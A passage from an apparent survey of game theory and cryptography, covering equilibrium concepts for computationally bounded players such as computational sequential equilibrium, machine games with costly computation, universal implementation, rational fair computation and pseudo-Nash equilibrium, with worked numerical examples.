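Suppose a mediator tells both players to swerve with probability 0.2, and tells one to swerve and the other to dare with probability 0.4 for each assignment of roles. Each player earns 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 on average, more than in any Nash equilibrium. A player told to swerve expects ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. Neither daring nor staying at home would give more, so this is a correlated equilibrium. But quitting leads to a Nash equilibrium worth at least 7/3, so no credible punishment deters quitting.

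In this game, the mediator could reach the same average payoff with different advice. If the mediator tells both players to stay at home with probability 0.4, and gives each of the three pairs of swerving and daring above with probability 0.2, each player still earns 3.2 on average but now expects 2.5 when told to swerve. Hubáček and colleagues prove that some games with four or more moves per player have no such replacement advice, so the players cannot reach those payoffs without an empty threat.

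Letting the dissatisfied player learn the advice last does not help. By then it is too late to quit, but the dissatisfied player can send the other player a complete record of what they have seen, so that the other player knows everything they know. Any stable way to continue is therefore an average of Nash equilibria, which gives the dissatisfied player at least their worst Nash equilibrium payoff. Revealing both recommendations gradually does not help either, for the same reason.

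Deposits let a player punish the other at no cost to themselves. In Hubáček and Yeo's scheme, reporting honestly whether the other player obeyed is therefore a best reply at every history, and following the scheme is subgame-perfect. But control over the other player's deposit makes extortion possible. A demand for money is not convincing on its own, because the extortioner could take the payment and destroy the deposit anyway. The extortioner can make it convincing with a second smart contract that confiscates their own money if they break their word.

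### An effective last round

A different objection applies to protocols that run for an unpredictable number of rounds so that players cannot reason backwards from a known last round and stop cooperating. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a standard example of this backward reasoning. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect outcome of repeating it any finite number of times is that the players play that equilibrium in every round.

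Kol and Naor argue that cryptography brings such a limit back. Suppose a protocol for rational secret sharing encrypts the players' shares in its first round, then runs fake rounds until the real one. A player can outwardly follow the protocol while testing one possible key per round and storing the right key when it is found. If there are K keys, the player has certainly found the right one by round K and can use it to obtain the secret alone. Round K is then effectively the last, so cooperation fails there and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. Fuchsbauer and colleagues' fake-round protocol has the same weakness, because the dealer hands out the masked secret at the start.

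With 128-bit keys, K is about 3 × 10^38. If each round has probability 1/4 of being the real one, the chance that the protocol lasts even 1,000 rounds is about 10^-125. The distant rounds therefore add almost nothing to a player's expected payoff at the start, and the protocol remains a computational Nash equilibrium. Kol and Naor argue that the permitted error hides the instability. In an exact Nash equilibrium, each strategy remains a best reply after any history that the players can reach by following the equilibrium, but in an approximate one, a strategy can be far from the best reply after a sufficiently rare history.

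One reply is to design protocols that stay stable however long they last. *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information* (Kol and Naor, 2008) does this using encryption in which some public keys are *meaningless*. A ciphertext made with such a key contains no information about the original message, even for someone with unlimited computing power. Without the private key, no efficient test distinguishes meaningless keys from meaningful ones.

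A modified version of Goldwasser and Micali's encryption has this property. The public key is a pair of numbers, N and x, and the code for a bit is a random square modulo N, multiplied by x if the bit is 1. If N = 15 and x = 2, the two bits have different codes, as in the original method, so the key is meaningful. If x = 4, the codes for both bits are 1 and 4 with equal probability, so the key is meaningless. For a large N with unknown factors, distinguishing meaningful keys from meaningless ones means distinguishing non-squares from squares modulo N.

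Each iteration of the protocol proceeds as follows:

1. The players jointly generate a public key, which is meaningful with probability β. Each receives one piece of the random seed behind it.
2. Each player encrypts their share of the secret with the public key and broadcasts the result.
3. A second joint computation checks the encrypted shares without revealing whether the key is meaningful.
4. The players simultaneously reveal their pieces of the seed and reconstruct the private key. If the public key was meaningful, they decrypt the shares and obtain the secret. Otherwise they start again with a new key.

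If a player withholds a piece of the seed in step 4, the iteration is probably meaningless and contains nothing to decrypt, and the others will stop cooperating. A player therefore does not gain by withholding if β is small enough and the secret is hard enough to guess. Searching through old keys doesn't help either, because all earlier iterations were meaningless. Following the protocol is thus a computational best response at the start of any iteration, even after 2^128 of them. Within an iteration, a lucky guess can still break the encryption, so Kol and Naor do not claim stability at every history.

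The other reply is to accept approximate equilibrium as it stands. According to Gradwohl and colleagues, players do not bother to deviate for a negligible gain. They also assume that players choose a program in advance, which blocks the backward argument because nobody reconsiders on reaching round K. A program limited to a fixed power of n steps could not reach that round. Kol and Naor measure running time in round t against n + t, so by round 2^n a player has had time to try every key.

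The second reply is enough for players who choose a program once and judge it by its expected payoff, because the chance of reaching round K is far too small to affect their choice. The backward argument matters only if players can revise their plans and expect one another to do so. Protecting against it requires two secure joint computations per iteration.

### Averaging over histories that look alike

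For behaviour off the expected path, Halpern and colleagues start instead from *sequential equilibrium*, in which players have beliefs about which history in an information set has occurred and choose a best reply given those beliefs. To define beliefs at histories that should never occur, game theorists consider slightly altered profiles in which every move has positive probability, and let the alterations shrink to zero.

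Information sets in a computational game are too fine for this purpose because they separate commitments to 0 from commitments to 1. Halpern and colleagues therefore replace them with the consistent groupings described earlier, whose cells reflect what an efficient player can tell apart.

A profile of programs M is a *computational sequential equilibrium* if there are profiles M^1, M^2, … that converge to M and give every move positive probability, and numbers δ_1, δ_2, … that converge to 0, with the following property. For every k and every player i there is a grouping consistent with M such that, for every cell I and every PPT program M′, some negligible function μ satisfies

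u_i(M^k given I) ≥ u_i(M^k, but player i switches to M′ at I, given I) − μ(n) − δ_k.

Both sides are averages over all the histories in the cell. In the envelope game, a program for Player 2 could store the right answers for a million commitment strings and win whenever one of them arrived. But with 128-bit strings, this happens with a probability of about 3 × 10^-33 if Player 1 commits honestly to a random bit, so the stored answers raise Player 2's average payoff by only about that much.

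If a computational game represents a finite game with perfect recall, every sequential equilibrium of the finite game has a corresponding computational sequential equilibrium. The proof modifies each program to play a random legal move with probability 2^(-nk), which makes every history possible but changes the outcomes only negligibly. In the resulting equilibrium, players interpret an unexpected message as a deviation in the finite game, not as a sign that somebody has broken the cryptography.

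Halpern and colleagues apply the result to their sealed-number lottery over Nash equilibria. If Player 1 destroys the envelope, the players use the Nash equilibrium that is worst for Player 1. They play an equilibrium in either case, so their choices are best replies whatever they believe about the number in the envelope. When commitments replace the envelope, the lottery is a computational sequential equilibrium. The proof works even if another lottery would be better for both players, so it also covers the lottery in chicken that gives each player 2.75.

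| | Threat-free equilibrium | Computational sequential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Two | Any |
| Hidden and simultaneous moves | Simultaneous moves at the end only | Allowed throughout |
| Games covered | Protocols in which players alternate | Games that represent a fixed finite game |
| Lotteries over Nash equilibria | Only if no other lottery is better for both | Any with rational probabilities |

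Neither result covers the private advice that gives each player 10/3 in chicken. Threat-free equilibrium needs the extension by Hubáček and colleagues to cover it. Computational sequential equilibrium does not cover it because the five-message protocol for private advice does not fit the definition of representation.

### Repeated games

Coordinated punishment in repeated games raises the same problem. The strategy that Halpern and colleagues use for three or more players is only an approximate Nash equilibrium, which doesn't guarantee that the punishers will want to punish. They may be better off forgiving, and a player who expects forgiveness has no reason to cooperate.

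When players are restricted to efficient programs, ordinary subgame perfection becomes unusable for a single cryptographic message. In *Not just an empty threat*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman therefore define a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium for such players. They show how to find an equilibrium of this kind, with credible punishments, efficiently in repeated games under standard cryptographic assumptions. Borgs and colleagues showed that without the restriction, even an approximate Nash equilibrium can be hard to find.

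## Charging for computation, and stating security as an equilibrium

Computational Nash equilibrium lets players use any polynomial-time program without reducing their payoff, but does not let them use slower programs. It therefore ignores how much computation a player does within the limit, even when the effort outweighs the gain.

### Machine games

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, put a price on computation instead. In a *machine game*, each player chooses a program, formally a Turing machine, and the program chooses the move. The game specifies:

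- the players and the programs available to them
- a probability distribution over *types*, where a player's type is the private information that their program receives as input
- a *complexity function* for each player, which gives a number for each program and each combination of input and random coins that the program reads
- a utility function for each player, which depends on everybody's types, moves and complexities

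Complexity can stand for running time, memory, program length or the effort of finding a better program than the recommended one. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, with programs in place of strategies.

Suppose a single player receives a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 and may say "prime", say "composite" or play safe. A right answer earns 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and playing safe earns 1. Any program that runs for two units of time or longer pays a charge of 2, and testing whether such a number is prime takes longer than that. The player then has three sensible options:

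- Testing the number and answering correctly earns 2 − 2 = 0.
- Always saying "composite" is wrong about 3% of the time and earns about −27 on average.
- Playing safe at once earns 1.

Playing safe is best, but if computation did not reduce the payoff, the player should always test. For any particular prime, a program that prints "prime" without testing would get a payoff of 2, but no fast program does this for every prime. A program can therefore be the best choice overall but not for the input that arrives. In ordinary games, a best strategy is also best for every type that can occur.

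Charging for computation also means that realization-equivalent strategies need not be payoff-equivalent. A program that tests the number and then plays safe regardless of the result has the same outcome distribution as one that plays safe at once, but it earns −1 instead of 1. Replacing a strategy with a realization-equivalent one can therefore destroy an equilibrium.

Some machine games have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose 1 is deducted from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using a program that randomizes. As in the version of matching pennies where coin flips used up steps, neither player will accept the extra deduction for randomizing, but no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if there is no deduction for randomizing, there are finitely many types, the players choose among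 finitely many deterministic programs and computable mixtures of them, and the game's probabilities and payoffs are computable.

### When a small advantage is not worth the effort

Halpern and Pass apply the idea to tennis. A server chooses left or right, and the receiver either guesses the side or doesn't try. A right guess wins a point from the server, a wrong guess loses one, and not trying leaves both with 0. Suppose the server makes 1,000 serves with a pseudorandom generator and a 128-bit seed, and no program within some time limit can predict the next serve with probability above ½ + 2^-40. As in matching pennies, a receiver who stays within the limit can expect to win at most about 1.8 × 10^-9 points. If the game deducts slightly more than one point for trying to guess, the receiver does better by not trying. Searching through all the seeds exceeds the time limit, and the deduction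 for it is more than the 1,000 points it could win. The server earns 0 against a receiver who doesn't try, and would incur a large penalty for using more than 128 coins. The two strategies therefore form an exact Nash equilibrium, with no allowance for negligible gains.

Charging for memory can also remove the incentive to defect in a known last round. Suppose that in each round of a prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 if they both cooperate and −3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player loses 5. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires a program that counts rounds. If round m has weight δ^m, with δ between ½ and 1, and there are N > 2 rounds, tit for tat by both players is an equilibrium whenever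 memory costs at least 2δ^N. With δ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, a charge of 0.00006 is enough.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. Any profile that programs can carry out becomes an equilibrium if using any other program lowers a player's utility enough. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this, but reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not optimal because switching takes effort. The same reasoning supports approximate equilibrium for protocols. If players can download the recommended program for free but would have to write any other program themselves, a gain of ε is not worth pursuing when the effort of writing lowers their utility by more than ε.

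### Universal implementation

The protocol of Dodis and colleagues replaces a mediator who gives advice for a particular game. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* defines a stronger replacement that must work for a whole class of machine games. The mediator F receives one input from each player and sends one message back to each. Using F honestly means sending the true input and then playing whatever F replies.

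A protocol M is a *universal implementation* of F with error ε if the following holds for every input length n and every game in the class. Whenever honest use of F is a robust equilibrium of the game with the mediator,

1. running M honestly is an ε(n)-Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players exchange messages instead, and
2. for every combination of types, M and F produce exactly the same distribution over moves.

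An equilibrium is *p-robust* if it survives any improvement in computers that reduces a program's complexity from c to some c′ with c ≤ p(n, c′). For example, if p(n, c′) = 2c′, it must survive computers up to twice as fast. The full definition also covers deviations by any coalition on a given list. A *strong* universal implementation must also ensure that if doing nothing is robustly best for a player or coalition when the others use F, it is within ε of a best reply when the others run M.

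The definition has no explicit privacy condition, but it affects privacy because it covers so many games. Suppose M reveals part of Player 1's input to Player 2. In some game in the class, this information may help Player 2 and hurt Player 1, perhaps because it saves Player 2 a long computation. Player 1 would then be willing to use F but not M, so M would not satisfy the definition. The definition still allows M to create new equilibria, as the known key did in the envelope game.

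### The equivalence with secure computation

Cryptographers define security through simulators, which turn deviations in the real game into deviations in the ideal game. The equivalence theorem uses a variant called *weak precise secure computation*. It is *precise* because in every run, if the simulated deviation has complexity t, the simulator's complexity is at most p(n, t). It is *weak* because the simulator may depend on the distinguisher it has to fool.

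Precision matters when computation reduces a player's utility. Suppose a deviation takes 10 steps in 99% of runs and 1,000 steps in the rest, or about 20 on average. A simulator that always takes 1,000 steps has the same worst case but takes about 50 times as many steps on average. The deviation could then be profitable in the real game even though its simulator is unprofitable in the ideal one, and the usual proof of equilibrium would fail.

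The computational version of the theorem concerns a mediator F that computes some function and a protocol M that computes the same function when everybody is honest. Its conditions are as follows:

- *Programs and payoffs*: for some polynomial T, the available programs are those that randomized circuits of size T(n) can carry out, and a circuit of size T(n) computes the payoffs. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.
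- *Preferences*: no player or coalition ever prefers a higher complexity for itself when everything else stays the same.
- *Complexity*: all games in the class use the same complexity functions, which polynomial-size randomized circuits can compute. Only the program that does nothing has complexity 0. Using F honestly and running M honestly have the same constant complexity.

Suppose M is a weak secure computation with precision p, and a player who sends nothing has the same effect as one who gives an empty input. Then for every polynomial T there is a negligible ε such that M is a strong universal implementation of F with robustness p and error ε. Conversely, if there is such an ε for every T, and moving output from one of a program's tapes to another adds no complexity, then M is a weak secure computation with precision p. A parallel theorem covers all programs that halt and uses statistical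 closeness instead of computational indistinguishability.

Running a cryptographic protocol takes more work than sending one message to a mediator, so Halpern and Pass meet the requirement of equal complexity by measuring complexity coarsely, for example by counting every n^2 steps as one unit. If every step lowered a player's payoff, there would be some game in which using the mediator was worthwhile but running the protocol was not.

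The proof that security implies equilibrium uses the game as a distinguisher, as in the transfer of payoffs between indistinguishable outcomes. To prove the converse, Halpern and Pass suppose that some deviation has no adequate simulator and construct a game that rewards players according to the distinguisher's output. In this game, doing nothing is a best reply with the mediator, but the deviation earns noticeably more with the protocol, so the protocol is not a strong universal implementation. If complexity is a coarse measure of program size plus worst-case running time, the theorem describes ordinary secure computation, except that the simulator may depend on the distinguisher.

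The equivalence implies that protecting against self-interested players is no easier than protecting against malicious ones, as long as the protocol has to work for essentially all payoffs. It can be easier for a narrower class of payoffs. Suppose honest play guarantees each player ½, undetected cheating earns at most 1, and a player who catches the other cheating can reduce the cheater's payoff to 0. If the protocol catches cheaters half the time, cheating earns at most ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ on average, which is no more than honest play. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models for cryptocurrencies, notes that the equivalence might let designers obtain secure computation by analysing a game, but finds it unclear whether this would be more efficient.

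### Secrecy as a guessing game

In *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, Asharov, Canetti and Hazay (2011) use a few carefully chosen payoffs instead of a large class of games. Two players run a protocol that computes a deterministic function of their inputs. Before each message, a player can only continue or quit. If one quits, the other learns of it at once, and both write down an output. Asharov and colleagues ask when continuing to the end is a computational Nash equilibrium.

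As an example of secrecy, suppose Player 1 is selling a painting with a secret minimum price of either 60 or 80, and Player 2 bids 100. The function reports only whether the bid is high enough. The answer is yes in both cases, so the protocol should not reveal which minimum Player 1 has. In the corresponding game, a fair coin flip determines the minimum. After the protocol, an efficient guessing program takes Player 2's view as input and outputs 60 or 80. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

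If Player 1 quits before the first message, the guess is right half the time and Player 1 expects a payoff of −½. If the guessing program can distinguish the two views with advantage δ, it is right with probability ½ + δ/2 after a complete run, so Player 1's expected payoff from continuing is −½ − δ/2. With δ = 0.2, for example, this is −0.6, so Player 1 gains 0.1 by quitting at the start.

In general, quitting at the start gains δ/2, which is negligible exactly when δ is. Asharov and colleagues prove that a protocol that computes its function correctly keeps inputs secret from players who may quit early if and only if continuing is a computational Nash equilibrium in every such game. The games cover every efficient guessing program, both players' secrets, and every pair of inputs that give the same output. The views are therefore indistinguishable exactly when no player can gain more than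 a negligible amount by quitting.

The game has to penalize Player 1, who owns the secret. If it instead rewarded Player 2 for a correct guess, Player 1 would have no reason to prevent the leak, and Player 2 would have no reason to quit a protocol that leaked.

A simpler game expresses correctness. A player earns 1 for the right output, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 for not starting. If the protocol gives a wrong output 1% of the time, running it earns 0.99 on average, so the player does better by not starting. Running the protocol is an equilibrium exactly when the probability of a wrong output is negligible.

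### Fairness and its limit

Fairness means that neither player should gain by quitting with more information than the other. Suppose each player holds a random bit and both want to know whether the two bits are equal. When either player quits, both write down their best guess. A player earns 1 if only their answer is right, −1 if only the other's is right, and 0 otherwise. A player's expected payoff is therefore their own chance of being right minus the other player's.

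These payoffs make a fully correct protocol impossible. Suppose the players alternate for 1,000 messages, after which both know the answer. Each message changes only its recipient's chance of being right. Write s_0 = ½ for the first sender's initial chance and s_i for the recipient's chance after message i. The recipient is then ahead of the sender by s_i − s_(i−1). These leads add up to

s_1000 − s_0 = 1 − ½ = ½,

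so at least one of them is 0.0005 or more. A player who quits immediately after that message expects at least 0.0005, while playing to the end earns 0. With k messages the gain is at least 1/(2k), which is not negligible if k is at most a fixed power of n.

Asharov and colleagues prove more generally that no protocol with polynomially many rounds is fair in this sense if it gives both players the right output with probability noticeably above ½. At ½ or below, fair protocols are possible. For example, a secure computation can give both players the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Neither player can tell which has happened, so the player who sees an output first is right half the time, as often as a player who guesses.

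This fairness is weaker than the usual cryptographic kind, in which both players learn the result or neither does. It allows one player to gain an advantage in a particular run if the other is equally likely to gain one.

### When players want the answer

Groce and Katz (2012), in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, argue that the impossibility result depends on payoffs that give the players no reason to compute anything. If both learn the answer, both earn 0. If both guess instead, each is right half the time, and the expected payoff is

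¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 = 0.

Even a trusted mediator who always told both players the answer would not make them better off. If running a protocol reduced their utility even slightly, they would rather guess.

Suppose each player earns ½ when both are right. Each then expects to earn ½ by using a trusted mediator, but only ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 1/8 by guessing. Groce and Katz prove that the players can do without the mediator in this case. More generally, suppose each player has a rule for guessing if the other refuses to take part, and that, given these rules, honest use of the mediator is a strict Nash equilibrium. If secure two-party computation is possible, there is a protocol that gives the right outputs with all but negligible probability, and following it is a computational Nash equilibrium.

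Like the fake-round protocol for secret sharing, this protocol hides the real round, but it needs no dealer. The players first run a secure computation that picks the real round and prepares a candidate answer for each player in each of n rounds. Candidates before the real round come from the guessing rules, and the rest are correct. The computation splits every candidate into two pieces, one for each player, and the players exchange the pieces round by round. If one player quits, the other outputs their own latest candidate.

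In the example, let each round be the real one with probability ¼ if no earlier round was. The candidates are fair coin flips both before and in the real round, so a candidate gives no hint about which round it belongs to. A player who quits after seeing one, before the other player receives theirs, expects at most

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 1/8 ≈ 0.34,

which is less than the ½ from continuing. For other functions a candidate can be a hint, so the probability of the real round may have to be lower. The chance that the real round falls beyond round n is negligible. At n = 100, it is about 3 × 10^-13.

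One player still gets ahead in the real round, but this no longer makes quitting worthwhile. In Asharov and colleagues' game, continuing to the end earns 0, so even the smallest expected lead makes quitting worthwhile. Here, a player who quits gives up ½ for a small chance of earning 1.

The result also holds when players can lie about their inputs or alter messages, as long as lying to the mediator would lower their payoff. The players then attach authentication codes to their messages and treat an invalid code as if the sender had quit. Groce and Katz leave the converse open, but conjecture that if such a protocol exists when players can lie, then either the players have a strict incentive to use the mediator honestly or the function can be computed with complete fairness.

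### Time limits, prices and chosen payoffs

A fixed time limit is the easiest of these approaches to apply, because it doesn't require knowing how much computation lowers the players' payoffs. But it ignores differences in effort, and the boundary is crude at any particular key length. A program that takes n^20 steps is within the limit, while trying all n-bit seeds, which takes 2^n steps, is over it. Yet at n = 128, the permitted program takes 2^140 steps, more than the 2^128 needed to try every seed.

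Machine games can charge for both programs, so the approach makes sense even for a single game of fixed size. But the answer then depends on the charges, which are hard to measure. Two strategies with indistinguishable outcomes may also no longer be nearly equal in value, since one may take far more computation.

Asharov, Canetti and Hazay keep the polynomial time limit. In the journal version (2015), they explain that they could have charged for computation instead, but wanted to stay close to standard cryptographic definitions. They obtain an exact translation between secrecy and equilibrium, but only for two players who compute a deterministic function and whose only possible deviation is to quit. They also choose payoffs that express the security property rather than what the players want. A seller who values a sale at 1 and loses 1 if the buyer guesses the minimum price would continue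 the protocol even if the buyer could guess that price 60% of the time, so running the protocol is an equilibrium for that seller even though it leaks the secret.

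## Pseudo-equilibrium: ignoring gains that no sample would show

Computational Nash equilibrium limits how much a deviation may gain on average. A deviation that almost never succeeds can still exceed this limit if the payoff from success is large enough. Psomas and colleagues think such gains should not count. In their view, a player with limited computing power should be indifferent between two payoff distributions that no efficient observer can tell apart, even if their means differ greatly. They propose *pseudo-Nash equilibrium*, which compares samples of the payoffs instead of their expected values.

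### From every test to one test

Indistinguishability alone cannot rank strategies, because it is symmetric. Suppose the prescribed strategy always earns 1 and a deviation always earns 0. Nobody would want to deviate, but a single sample distinguishes the two payoffs. A definition that required them to be indistinguishable would therefore exclude this equilibrium.

Psomas and colleagues next consider a one-sided version. Let X_n be the payoff from the prescribed strategy and Y_n the payoff from the deviation. The one-sided version drops the absolute value from the advantage and requires only that

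Pr[D(Y_n) = 1] − Pr[D(X_n) = 1]

be negligible or below zero for every distinguisher D. The hope is that D may now pick out X_n as often as it likes when X_n is better. But as long as every efficient test counts, dropping the absolute value changes nothing, because swapping a test's two outputs reverses the sign of the difference. In the example, the test that outputs 1 on a payoff of 0 gives a difference of 1, so the good equilibrium still fails.

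Psomas and colleagues reject this version because the best test may have little to do with expected payoffs. For instance, the test separates the earlier fair bets of 1 and 10, although their means are equal. Many Nash equilibria of ordinary games would fail for this reason.

They therefore keep only one test, which draws the same number of samples of each payoff and checks which average is higher. The result can depend on the number of samples. Suppose one payoff is always 1, while the other is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 10.

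| Samples of each payoff | Risky payoff has the higher average | Sure payoff has the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 0.003% |

A test with one sample would favour the payoff with the lower mean. The definition avoids this by letting the number of samples grow with n.

### The definition

Write X̄ and Ȳ for the averages of m independent samples from X_n and from Y_n. X *computationally mean-dominates* Y, written X ≳ Y, if for every constant c ≥ 1 there are constants d > c and n_0 such that, with m = n^d samples,

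Pr[Ȳ ≥ X̄] − Pr[X̄ ≥ Ȳ] < 1/n^c for every n ≥ n_0.

Ties appear in both probabilities and cancel, so the left side is Y's *lead*, meaning how much more often Y has the higher average than X does. The constant c sets how small the lead must be, and d sets how many samples the test takes. The condition requires only one suitable d for each c, even if Y's lead is larger at other sample sizes.

A profile σ is a *pseudo-Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ of that player,

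U_i(σ) ≳ U_i(σ′, σ_−i).

Here U_i is the random payoff itself, not its expected value u_i. In games that use cryptography, the strategies are PPT programs. *On Finitely Repeated Games and Pseudo-Nash Equilibria* (Chou and Geanakoplos, 1985) made an earlier, unrelated use of the name, for equilibria of repeated games in which players may do anything in the last period.

Each of the two equilibrium concepts for limited players can be broken by deviations that would not break the other. The table shows which deviations would break each one, assuming that the prescribed strategy always earns 0.

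| What the deviation earns | Breaks a computational Nash equilibrium? | Breaks a pseudo-Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | Yes | Yes |
| 1 with probability 2^-n, otherwise 0 | No | No |
| 2^(2n) with probability 2^-n, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
| 2^-n for certain | No | Yes |

Pseudo-Nash equilibrium thus allows deviations whose gains are rare, while computational Nash equilibrium allows those whose gains are small on average. A sure gain of 2^-n breaks a pseudo-Nash equilibrium because the deviation has the higher average in every sample. But noise can hide the same gain. If both payoffs also include a fair bet of 1, the extra 2^-n affects which average is higher only when the two sets of bets have equal totals. With a million samples, the deviation's probability of having the higher average exceeds the original strategy's by only about 0.0006, and this difference shrinks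 as the sample grows.

### Agreement with Nash in fixed games

In a fixed game, the payoffs have the same distribution at every n, and only the number of samples grows. Psomas and colleagues prove that if the payoffs of such a game are bounded, its pseudo-Nash equilibria are exactly its Nash equilibria.

Suppose first that two payoffs have means that differ by Δ, and that all values lie within a range of width R. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that the payoff with the higher mean also has the higher average with probability at least

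1 − 4e^(−mΔ²/(8R²)).

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and two strategies' mean payoffs differ by 0.01, the better strategy has the higher average over a million samples with probability above 99.99%. Any deviation that raises the mean payoff therefore shows a higher sample average once the sample is large enough, and a deviation that lowers the mean does not.

Equal means matter because players in a mixed equilibrium are usually indifferent between several moves. For example, one move might always give a payoff of 1, while another gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With ten samples, the sure payoff has the higher average 35% of the time and the risky one 26% of the time. With 10,000 samples, these figures differ by about a third of a percentage point. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, which measures how quickly averages approach a bell curve, such a gap shrinks at least as fast as a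 multiple of 1/√m, where m is the number of samples. With n^(2c+2) samples, the gap is below 1/n^c for large n, so each payoff mean-dominates the other.

Nash and pseudo-Nash equilibria no longer agree when payoffs grow with n. Let X_n be 0 or 2 depending on a fair coin, and let Y_n be 2^(2n) with probability 2^-n and otherwise 0. Their means are 1 and 2^n. In n^d samples, the probability that Y_n is ever nonzero is at most n^d/2^n, while X_n is almost certainly nonzero at least once. At n = 40, with 64,000 samples, the chance that Y_n has the higher average is about 6 × 10^-8. X therefore mean-dominates Y, but not the reverse. If a player chooses between the two, choosing X is only a pseudo-Nash equilibrium and choosing Y is only a Nash equilibrium.

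Psomas and colleagues count it as an advantage that a game with a Nash equilibrium also has a pseudo-Nash equilibrium but may not have a computational one. The first claim follows from the theorem for fixed games with bounded payoffs, but it fails for some families of games whose players must use PPT programs. In the puzzle race of Halpern, Pass and Reichman, a player can always switch to a program that solves more puzzles and wins almost every time. That gain is easy to detect from samples, so the race has no pseudo-Nash equilibrium among PPT programs either, although it has a Nash equilibrium without the time limit.

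### Swapping indistinguishable payoffs

If X and Y are computationally indistinguishable, each mean-dominates the other. To prove this, suppose Y had a lead of δ over X in averages of m samples. Consider a test that receives m samples from an unknown source, draws m samples of its own from X, and outputs 1 if the unknown source has the higher average, flipping a coin to break ties. If the unknown source is X, either average is equally likely to be higher, so the test outputs 1 with probability ½. If the source is Y, the probability is ½ + δ/2. The test's advantage is δ/2, and the hybrid argument turns it into a one-sample test with advantage δ/(2m). If δ were at least 1/n^c at infinitely many n, this would contradict indistinguishability.

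A second result concerns three ensembles. If X ≳ Y, and X̂ is indistinguishable from X, then X̂ ≳ Y. Suppose instead that X̂ did not mean-dominate Y. Then for some c, Y would have a lead over X̂ of at least 1/n^c at infinitely many n, for every sample size n^d with d > c. But since X ≳ Y, there is a sample size of this kind at which Y's lead over X is below 1/n^(c+1) for all large n. A test can take that many samples from the unknown source, draw as many from Y, and compare the averages. Its advantage between X and X̂ is at least

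½(1/n^c − 1/n^(c+1)),

which is about 0.005 for c = 1 and n = 100. This is not negligible, so X and X̂ would be distinguishable after all. The same argument works if an indistinguishable ensemble replaces Y instead of X.

The earlier theorem on the transfer of payoffs applies only to payoffs that grow no faster than a fixed power of n. These results do not need that limit because they do not require the means to stay close. For example, replacing a payoff of 0 with the long shot raises the mean from 0 to 2^n but leaves every comparison with a third payoff unchanged.

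### From the ideal game to the real game

The main theorem compares an ideal game, in which the players call on a trusted party (for example, to hold their commitments), with a real game, in which they run a protocol instead. If the protocol is secure against any one deviating player and payoffs are efficiently computable from the outcome, then replacing each call to the trusted party with a run of the protocol turns every pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game into one of the real game.

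The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some deviation in the real game had a noticeable lead over the prescribed strategy. Security guarantees a simulator, which is a deviation in the ideal game whose results, and therefore payoffs, are indistinguishable from those of the real deviation. The payoffs from following the prescribed strategies in the two games are also indistinguishable. Replacing both real payoffs with their ideal counterparts does not change which one dominates, so the simulator would have a noticeable lead in the ideal game. This contradicts the assumption that the ideal profile is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

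For Halpern and colleagues, a sequence of games represents one fixed finite game only if every history in the larger games has a matching history in the fixed game. The theorem of Psomas and colleagues has no such requirement, so it also covers protocols that take several messages for one action, and commitments that bind only efficient senders. This wider coverage does not depend on the new equilibrium concept. If payoffs grow no faster than a power of n, the same simulator carries a computational Nash equilibrium from the ideal game to the real one, as in the proof by Dodis and colleagues for private advice. Comparing samples makes a difference when payoffs grow faster.

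The theorem also holds in only one direction, since the real game can have additional equilibria, such as those in which both players know the key to a commitment. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium permits empty threats because it coincides with Nash equilibrium in fixed games.

To apply the theorem, a game theorist still has to find a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game. If the ideal game is fixed and its payoffs are bounded, an ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough. If payoffs grow with n, a Nash equilibrium may depend on a large but very unlikely payoff and so not be a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which has to be checked separately.

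### The guessing game

Player 1 commits to a string of n bits, Player 2 guesses the string, and Player 1 opens the commitment. If Player 2 guesses ℓ bits correctly, Player 1 pays 2^ℓ. If Player 1 refuses to open the commitment, Player 1 pays the maximum, 2^n.

In the ideal game, if Player 1 picks the string at random, Player 2 earns (3/2)^n on average, as calculated earlier. Every guess gives the same distribution of payoffs, so no guess is better than another. The same holds for Player 1's choice of string when Player 2 guesses at random. Random play is therefore both a Nash equilibrium and a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

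Even honest players would not observe the mean of (3/2)^n in practice. At n = 1,000, more than 99% of it comes from plays in which Player 2 gets at least 620 bits right, which happens with probability below 10^-12. A million plays would almost certainly include no such play, so the average over the million would be far below the mean.

Suppose the commitment in the real game uses a random n-bit key, and anyone who tries the right key can recognise it and read the string. Player 2 can test 10,000 keys before guessing. The chance of finding the right one is 10,000/2^n, and finding it is worth 2^n points, so the search adds almost 10,000 points to Player 2's expected payoff at any large n. Random play is therefore not a computational Nash equilibrium. At n = 100, however, the chance that the search succeeds even once in a million plays is about 8 × 10^-21. Random play is still a pseudo-Nash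 equilibrium, by the transfer theorem.

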